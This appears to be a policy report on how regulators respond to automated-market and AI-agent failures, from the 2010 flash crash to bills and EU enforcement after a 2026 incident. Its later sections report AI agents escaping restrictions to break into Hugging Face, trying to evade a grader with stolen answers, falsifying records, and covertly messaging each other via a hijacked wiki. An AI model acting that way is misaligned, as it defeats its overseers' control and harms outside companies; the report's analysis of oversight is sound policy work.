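On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent share prices down sharply as American markets opened. The limit up–limit down system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. It was working as designed, but the halts made it harder for traders to work out what exchange-traded funds were worth.

A fund that owns shares in 100 companies should cost about as much as those shares. Traders keep the two in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some of the shares could not trade, traders could no longer calculate the fund's value with confidence, and many stopped buying. The fund's price then fell until trading in the fund halted. When trading resumed, the new price was often wrong, which set off another halt.

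The repair took more than two years, until November 2017. After a halt, trading now resumes only once the share's main exchange has held an auction, which matches buyers and sellers at one moment. The SEC reports that prices after halts have since been stable, including during the volatile days of February 2018, although by 2019 no event like that of August 2015 had fully tested the repair.

Narrower price bands stop more bad trades, but they also interrupt more justified price changes. When the SEC made the system permanent on 11 April 2019, it also approved narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the trading day. The exchanges' data suggested that this could make prices hit the limits up to four times as often in that period. The exchanges expected traders to adapt and promised to check whether they did.

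This is good evidence for learning from failures. The exchanges ran limit up–limit down as a trial for six years, published data on it and changed it repeatedly. If officials had made a rule permanent in 2010, without that experience, it would probably have been worse. But this approach worked only because the failures were survivable and the regulator kept paying attention for nine years.

### Finding out who did what

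The slowest remedy was the consolidated audit trail, which the SEC (2010) proposed on 26 May, twenty days after the crash. It was meant to speed up attribution by letting regulators follow every order across all the exchanges in a single system. Without one, investigators had to assemble the history of the crash from separate records.

The cost of the consolidated audit trail was a problem from the beginning. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Consolidated Audit Trail* gives the SEC's original estimate as $4 billion to set up and $2.1 billion a year to run. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reports that by 2016, after the plan had changed, operating costs were projected at up to $55 million a year. The projection later rose above $248 million. People also objected to the government holding so much data about investors.

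The dispute over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail has lasted longer than the system took to build. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) describes a 25 July 2025 ruling that struck down the SEC's division of the costs but left the system running. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the SEC then split the charge for each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker for two years. Sixteen years after the 2010 flash crash, that arrangement is also being challenged in court, according to SIFMA's *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026).

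In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with 22 counts that included fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Sarao had placed orders for thousands of E-mini contracts shortly before the crash and planned to cancel them, which would have made it look as if more people wanted to sell. The investigators' 2010 report had not mentioned him. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

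The CFTC also tried to regulate trading programs directly. Its proposed Regulation AT of November 2015 would have made many firms register, test their programs and keep their source code available for officials to inspect. Trading firms strongly opposed giving officials access to the code, which they regarded as their most valuable secret. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016. In 2020 it abandoned the proposal and instead adopted three short principles that make the futures exchanges responsible for preventing disruptions and reporting serious ones.

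Futures exchanges may well be better than officials at designing such controls, as the five-second pause in 2010 suggests. But each exchange mainly sees its own market. The flash crash spread within minutes from futures in Chicago to shares on many other exchanges, so someone still has to watch how markets affect one another.

### What supervisors are doing about AI agents

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the country's central bank, of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was running simulations to look for herding, in which many agents buy or sell together.

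Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in Portugal on 30 June that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). If many agents respond in the same way to the same event, they could make a fall in prices worse. Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

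Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule, a threshold or a date. She also said that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does would probably be unrealistic. In the Reuters article *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers described the speech as a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

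Other supervisors are at a similar stage. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, on a simulated market whose traders are agents built on language models. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on how firms should adopt AI. A week later, the leaders of the G7 countries asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks further.

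British authorities have been more concrete about cyberattacks, which Breeden called her most immediate concern. In May they published steps for financial firms to take against attacks that use advanced AI. The difference is partly reasonable, because such attacks are already possible, while large-scale trading by AI agents is not yet common.

### A simulation of joint selling

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) simulates agents that manage people's savings, and its results suggest which limits on AI agents might work. Each agent invests one client's money in cash and the shares of 20 large American companies. It forms a view of each share, checks the client's risk every day and trades immediately. The underlying share prices come from reshuffled blocks of real returns from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades then push them up or down. In the main version, the agents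 manage 5% of the market.

Many clients would depend on the same few AI models. In September 2026 a single provider accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, and models from different providers also tend to agree. Kohli calculates how many independent investors the agents' views amount to when there are very many clients:

independent views = 1 / [(1 − h) × (r + (1 − r) × H)]

The term h is the part of an agent's view that is personal to its client, which Kohli sets at 0.4. Of the remainder, r is the part that all models share, which he sets at 0.48. H measures how concentrated the providers are, from near 0 for many small ones to 1 for a single provider. It is currently about 0.66. The answer is about 2, and replacing today's providers with countless small ones would raise that only to about 3.5.

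The whole market fell in the simulation because automatic rules meant to protect clients led the agents to sell together. The agents' shared views did not cause the fall. An agent that starts to prefer one share usually sells another to pay for it, so shared views can crowd clients into the same companies without much reducing the total they invest.

Half of the agents, for example, have a volatility target. If a client's portfolio should swing by no more than 12% a year and the measured swings rise to 16%, the agent cuts the client's shares to 12/16, or 75%, of their planned level. Other agents measure risk the same way and sell at the same time. Their selling moves prices further, which raises measured risk and can lead to more selling. Some agents also halve a client's shares once the portfolio has lost more than 15%.

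In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by at least 1.41%. When they managed 15% of the market, they pushed it down by at least 2.16%. Automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month caused about half to two-thirds as much damage. Kohli then measured how several remedies changed the size of these falls.

| Measure | Change in falls from joint selling |
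|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | No clear change |
| Much more personal advice | 6% larger |
| Strong random variation in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spreading trades over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' daily trading once it passes 20% of market volume | 35% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| The last three measures together | 63% smaller |

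The three measures that worked all stop agents from acting at the same time. Together they had no measurable cost for clients, and the reduction stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli changed the main assumptions. The cap restricted trading on about 15% of days on its own, but on fewer than 1% with the other two measures in place.

Competition among providers did not reduce joint selling, but it did limit the damage from a single compromised model. When Kohli fed false information to one provider's agents, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. A regulator concerned about compromised models would therefore have a good reason to encourage competition.

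Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, and the three measures together reduced this to 2.5 points. In the slower crisis of 2008, the market's lowest point was slightly higher with the agents than without them, because the agents had sold early and bought again before the end.

The exact figures are uncertain because nobody yet has data on large numbers of real AI agents managing savings. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and do not run on language models. The simulation also leaves out traders who would anticipate the selling and might steady prices by buying or worsen the fall by selling first.

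For that reason, the simulation shows a correlated failure rather than a strategic one. Real agents might learn that others spread their selling over five days, and then sell everything on the first day to get a better price. Kohli applied each measure to all the agents at once, so the results do not show whether firms would keep to a slow schedule voluntarily. Firms would probably need a common rule.

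### Acting before a crash or speaking before one

Supervisors have so far mostly discussed and studied AI trading agents. Even so, they are responding earlier than in 2010, when the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares only after the crash. They also already have the remedies from that period, such as price bands and brokers' checks, which apply to an order whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent sends it. European Union rules in force since 2018, which Britain kept after it left, require firms to test their trading programs and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

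These remedies work best against sudden crashes and faulty orders. Selling that builds up over five days could get past them, because each day's price moves might stay within the limits. Kohli's simulation included the current American rule that halts trading across the whole market when it falls 7%, and the agents still caused the losses described above.

The kill switch for faulty AI models that Breeden described might also miss this failure, because none of the agents in Kohli's main simulation was faulty. Each was following a risk limit that made sense for its client. Without waiting for new laws, supervisors could ask firms which risk settings their agents use and how many clients share them. If the settings were very similar, supervisors could press firms to vary them while the agents still manage little money.

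A cap on AI agents' trading would take more preparation than the trading pauses of 2010. Exchanges could introduce those pauses within five weeks because they already controlled all trading in a share. To cap only agents' trading, they would also have to know which orders come from agents, and brokers have no general duty to tell them.

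## What governments did after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators approved new trading pauses within five weeks because the exchanges already had the power to stop trading. Few officials had similar power over AI agents when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Congress had not even passed a law on how AI companies should report incidents, so its members started by introducing bills. None of the four bills below had become law by early December.

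| Bill | Introduced in 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Late June | Make AI developers report safety incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Make large developers able to slow or shut down their models, and let the government order them to do it |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Make developers of the most advanced models report serious incidents, make the largest accept outside checks, and let the government suspend a model temporarily |
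| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use AI agents |

### Bills that were older than the attack

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the reporting bill about a month before the public heard of the attack. A broader proposal already included a similar requirement, but PYMNTS reports that Moran thought a separate bill could win bipartisan support and pass sooner.

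The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the attack. Moran and Ted Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the date stamp suggests the text was not written in response.

The FRONTIER Act is older still, having begun as part of a long discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft on 4 June. Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the draft, narrowing its limits on state law and sharpening its rules on audits and reporting. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, later endorsed the bill.

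The attack gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors a new argument for the bill more than new provisions to put in it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Erin Houchin calling the attack the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A month later, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still trying to add language about containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

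Progress slowed once the bills reached Congress. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

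Some of the disagreement is over a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting and independent audits. Supporters want one national standard. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this limit on states and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations.

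As written, the bills also conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, while the FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders the only way the federal government could restrict an advanced model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

Any bill that Congress has not passed expires when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors then have to reintroduce it. Ted Lieu seems to have had this deadline in mind when he said in August that the AI kill switch bill had to pass in 2026 (Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

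### Whether the bills would have helped in July

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that was not in force during the attack, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would let the government step in if a model evaded shutdown orders, escaped control, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. A company that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

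None of this would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody connected the attack with OpenAI until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, so the government would not have known which company to call. OpenAI could already shut down its own agents but did not know that it needed to.

A duty to report incidents had a better chance of helping. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control (Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). If OpenAI had reported the unauthorised internet access that its staff saw in late May, a federal office could have known about it well before the break-in.

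That depends on the staff recognising what they had seen, which they did not do at the time. A legal duty would still have given them a reason to ask whether the event counted, and might have brought in colleagues who knew about the later alerts. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

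### One developer at a time

Rules for individual developers suit the July attack fairly well, because all the agents in it belonged to OpenAI, but are much less suited to other multi-agent failures.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in "a single incident". The incident must also involve the model helping someone to make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

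If shops' pricing agents, built by three developers, kept a drink 20 cents too expensive over five billion sales, buyers would lose $1 billion. This failure would not meet the definition, however long it went on, because the loss would be gradual, no property would be damaged, and no agent would have escaped anyone's control.

The AI Kill Switch Act counts economic damage, so it might cover more of these cases, but shutting down a model can be a poor remedy for them. Suppose eight of the twenty clinics in the earlier example use agents built on the same model, and the government shuts that model down during the flu outbreak. The shared service can handle the 8,400 requests from the other twelve clinics, but the eight clinics lose all 5,600 of their renewals, more than the 4,000 that failed in the overload.

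Incident reports could reveal some interactions between companies' agents, even though no bill is designed for this purpose. If two developers reported trouble on the same marketplace in the same week, the office receiving both reports could compare them. But each developer would first have to notice a problem with its own model, and in a failed negotiation both models may have done what their owners wanted.

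The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem of interacting agents, because it concerns the organisations that use agents as well as the companies that build models. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and a continuously updated inventory of every agent an organisation runs. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said he wanted companies to know who was behind the agents on their networks. Knowing this would make attribution easier when agents from several companies interact.

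But most organisations could ignore the standards, which would bind only federal agencies and, in effect, companies bidding for federal contracts. An inventory also lists a company's agents without showing how they will behave with somebody else's. A related bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. Those bodies would also check sellers one by one.

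### The White House chose voluntary measures

The Trump administration was already working on a framework for reviewing advanced models before their release. In early August it showed the final version to a few companies but did not let them photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The attack on Hugging Face was such an incident, and OpenAI had disclosed it about two weeks earlier.

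The framework was also vague about which models it covered. A source told Axios that companies were more or less expected to recognize when they were building a new frontier model. More than two dozen advocates asked the White House to publish the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). An unpublished framework may help the government review a model, but other companies can't learn from it.

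On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Lau and colleagues report that participating companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord was a considerable change for Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month.

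In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose head promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February 2027. On 16 October three federal agencies took a more practical step and published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents that occur while companies train or test agents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to place monitoring systems out of agents' reach.

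This advice addresses the July attack well, and the agencies produced it in twelve weeks, which is quick for a government document. But companies can ignore it, and it covers training and tests, so it would not help a shop whose AI purchasing agent has trouble with a supplier's agent.

### Investigations in Washington and Brussels

Investigators could use their existing powers without waiting for a new law. Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions about the attack and the company's response by 1 October, and planned a Senate subcommittee inquiry. The FTC went further: by mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent incidents and the companies' safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

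The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the office did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

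Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents that happen during research.

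Like the bills, these inquiries mostly concern each company's control of its own models, but they could still produce useful evidence about how agents interact. The independent investigators of the July attack saw only a period that OpenAI had chosen, while a regulator can demand the earlier messages and ask who at the company read them.

### A safety pact between companies

Three state legislators who had written their states' AI safety laws decided that governments were moving too slowly. On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them calling the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". They added that a pact should not replace government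 action.

Later that month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to slowing down. The leaders of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the idea without committing themselves. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots then filed a proposed class action, alleging that the coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. Even without a ruling, the complaint could discourage companies from discussing how their agents should deal with one another.

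The proposed pact concerns how fast companies develop AI, so it would not settle how one company's agent should bargain with another's. It would help with multi-agent failures mainly by allowing more time to prepare for them, and perhaps by getting rival companies used to negotiating about safety.

### Fast drafting and slow decisions

*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that seven weeks from a discussion draft to a bill is fast for Congress. People who favor learning from failures can also cite the October subpoenas, the European inquiry and the ten practices, which all came within about three months.

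Three of the four bills existed, at least as drafts, before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafting is weaker evidence for their view than it seems. The attack brought attention to these existing proposals, and the sponsors' speed shows the value of preparing early.

The attack had been detected and attributed by 21 July, and almost all the time since then has gone into deciding how to respond. Putting a decision into effect would add more delay. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act on 1 March 2027, with their present timetables, the main FRONTIER rules would be due 180 days later, in late August 2027, thirteen months after OpenAI's disclosure. The standards for organisations that use agents would be due in March 2028, more than nineteen months after the disclosure. California passed two AI safety laws in September, but they give the state until January 2028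 to designate independent evaluators and until January 2029 to set up a register of auditors.

Failing to pass a complicated law in less than five months, in an election year, does not make Congress unusually slow, and a hurried law might have been worse. But companies can release several generations of agents in nineteen months, so Congress is poorly suited to respond first to a fast failure.

Policymakers can also turn to other issues before they reach a decision. By September three senators were negotiating a new AI safety bill, but LaCasse reports that they were motivated mainly by a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. In November much of the debate in Washington was about Nvidia's chip sales to China.

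The November elections may have reopened the question. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The new majority can issue subpoenas from January, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists AI companies among many planned subjects of investigation. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. The roundup suggests that the states may act faster than Congress.

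### What past crises needed to produce a treaty

National rules can cover only some of the agents that interact online. The newsletter The Option Space examined past crises and identified five conditions that helped them lead to international agreements. The table compares the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 with the July attack.

| Condition | Chernobyl | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| A capable institution already exists | Yes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No body with comparable standing |
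| The cause is clear | Yes, after early concealment | Yes, OpenAI took responsibility |
| The harm crosses borders | Yes, fallout spread across Europe | Little harm, though OpenAI's agents also got into Australian government websites |
| Governments' interests align | Enough to negotiate | Weakly |
| A solution is ready | Yes, the IAEA could draft treaties quickly | Partly, since proposals for incident reporting existed |

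Outsiders noticed both Chernobyl and the July attack before the people responsible said anything. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's radiation two days after the explosion, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under pressure. Even so, governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months, one on warning other countries and one on helping them. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. According to the newsletter, the same work would probably have taken years without the IAEA.

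The response to ozone depletion is an even clearer case of preparation. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers found the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations already had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

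These comparisons can't establish that all five conditions are necessary, because the newsletter drew the conditions from a small number of well-known cases. But severity alone was clearly not enough. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, perhaps partly because the main treaties already existed.

Political alignment may be the hardest condition to meet for AI agents. In the week the Stop Rogue AI Act appeared, American officials were urging the other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI. However, the United States and China later announced a channel for discussing AI incidents.

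The July attack resembles the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 more than Chernobyl. A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but it released little radiation and did no harm abroad. No treaty followed, but within nine months the American nuclear industry had set up and funded an institute that inspected members' plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, the institute became the model for a worldwide association. AI companies could build something similar from the auditors and the review committee they promised in September. They would have to test agents from different companies together, though, whereas the institute could inspect nuclear plants one at a time.

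## Which failures existing laws and regulators can reach

The existing laws that cover failures among AI agents mostly deal with one company or one AI system at a time. They work best when an investigator can identify a firm that broke a rule, and less well when every agent did what its owner wanted. Srinivasan (2026) criticises emerging liability rules for assuming a single agent, when an agent that receives a request may now pass parts of it to specialised agents from different companies.

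### How the EU AI Act divides responsibility

The European Union's AI Act does not define an agent, as adamleonsmith explains in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. It treats agents as AI systems, and a company's duties depend on its role and on how risky the system or the underlying model is. The heaviest duties apply to the most advanced general-purpose models and to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

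Suppose an employer screens applications with an agent that one firm built on another firm's model. Many applicants use writing agents from a third firm. The writing agents learn which phrases score well, the screening agent becomes stricter in response, and people who write their own applications stop getting interviews. The table applies the Act's main duties to this case, drawing on Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Mila research institute in Quebec.

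| Company | Role under the Act | Main duty | What it probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the screening agent's model | Model provider | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Where and how others use the model |
| Builder of the screening agent | Provider of a high-risk system | Analyse foreseeable risks and, after release, interactions with other systems | How the writing agents work |
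| The employer | Deployer | Follow the builder's instructions and watch for risks | Whether other employers have the same problem |
| Builder of the writing agent | Provider of a lower-risk system | Little beyond telling people that they are dealing with AI | Why employers reject applicants |

All four companies could do their duty while the failure continued. Nugteren points out that providers must each analyse the interactions their own system encounters, but that they have no mechanism for sharing what they find.

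The duty to analyse foreseeable risks could still become useful. As more applicants use agents, the builder of the screening agent will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. The builder can't test the screening agent against every agent it might meet, but a regulator could reasonably expect tests against a few writing agents that applicants might plausibly use.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also close one possible loophole. If several linked agents jointly serve a high-risk purpose, they count as one system, so a firm cannot avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision among small agents. The applicants' writing agents would probably not count as part of that system, because other people control them and they serve a different purpose.

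Incident reports also go to different authorities, with providers of the most advanced models reporting to the European Commission's AI Office and providers of high-risk systems reporting to national authorities. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports on high-risk systems as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But if a pattern involved several firms, each would report only the part in its own logs. Rejected applicants might notice the pattern first, but Nugteren finds no way for outsiders to submit such observations under the draft, citing Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz's *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026).

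A company may not know that its agent contributed to a failure. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a group's failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2%. Human experts took more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of cases. Newer models may do better, but the researchers had complete logs, and a company whose agent deals with other firms' agents usually won't.

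Most of this has also yet to take effect. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### What the Commission can enforce now

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, in its guide to these powers).

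These powers could help against a correlated failure. If hundreds of firms' agents run on the same model and go wrong together, the Commission can go to the one company that made the model. The powers help less when agents on different models fail to reach a deal, because each model may be acceptable by itself.

The AI Office prefers to start by talking informally with providers, and it has few staff to do more than that. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 staff just before the AI Act enforcement powers took effect, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but the new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

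For some rules, two regulators could be responsible for the same conversation. The AI Office enforces the transparency rules when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, while national authorities handle most other systems (European Commission, 2026). If an agent OpenAI built on its own model and a small firm's agent built on another company's model misled a customer together, the AI Office would be responsible for the first agent and a national authority for the second.

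An early test of the reporting rules involved a group of OpenAI's agents, which took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI has also sent the European Commission an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

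OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki messages caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. This matters because the early signs of a multi-agent failure may well be agents behaving strangely before they do any damage. The messages that OpenAI's staff saw in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, were such a sign.

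### Whether research testing is exempt

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July attack therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The test was internal, the model that did most of the work was unreleased, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market. The Next Web interprets the reporting duty the same way in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

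The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if OpenAI had already put it on the market. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, also reads the exemption more narrowly, as ending once a company starts using a system internally, even if it never sells it. Apollo Research admits that this is less certain for general-purpose models, because one of the Act's scope clauses mentions only placing such models on the market. Its reading would help regulators more with agents that write a company's own software than with the July attack, which happened during a test.

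The Commission may have another route. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission has already asked AI companies about test conditions, including whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company can answer such questions without accepting that the Act covers its tests, so the dispute may last until a formal case settles it.

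The exemption sensibly gives researchers room to experiment before they have a product. But developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, often with safeguards switched off. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

### Why American states may not have required a report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, applies the definition to the July attack on Hugging Face. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over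 $1 billion in damage. The attack hurt nobody and did limited financial harm, so only the fourth category could apply, and an incident must meet all three of that category's elements.

| Element | Reason to think the attack met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding it |
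| This happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking skills in isolation, not inviting an attack on a real company | The attack did happen during a hacking test |
| It demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe | The agents attacked a company without a person directing them | The harm was small and far removed from mass injury or damage |

Arnold and Llerena consider the third element the hardest to meet. Even moderate doubts about each element add up. To use invented figures, if the chances of meeting the three were 80%, 80% and 25%, and were independent, the chance of meeting all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 16%. A company's lawyers would face the same kind of calculation.

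Evidence that emerged after Arnold and Llerena wrote in July strengthens the case on the first element. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to avoid an automated grader and had falsified some records. Finding this took expert investigators days of work with OpenAI's transcripts. A government would need the company's report to learn whether the agents had deceived anyone, but these laws require the company to report only if the agents had.

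A mandatory report might not have revealed much anyway, because the states ask for little more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were far more detailed. State officials can also investigate without these laws. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web.

The definition fits interacting agents from different companies even less well. Two firms' purchasing agents could collude without either one deceiving its developer, and a deadlock between them would involve no deception.

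### Prices that rise without an agreement

Nugteren suggests leaving cartel-like collusion to competition law. Its penalties are strong, but American prosecutors generally have to prove that sellers made an agreement, and European authorities have to prove an agreement or some other deliberate coordination. A shop that reads its rival's public prices and matches them usually breaks no law, even if both shops' customers pay more.

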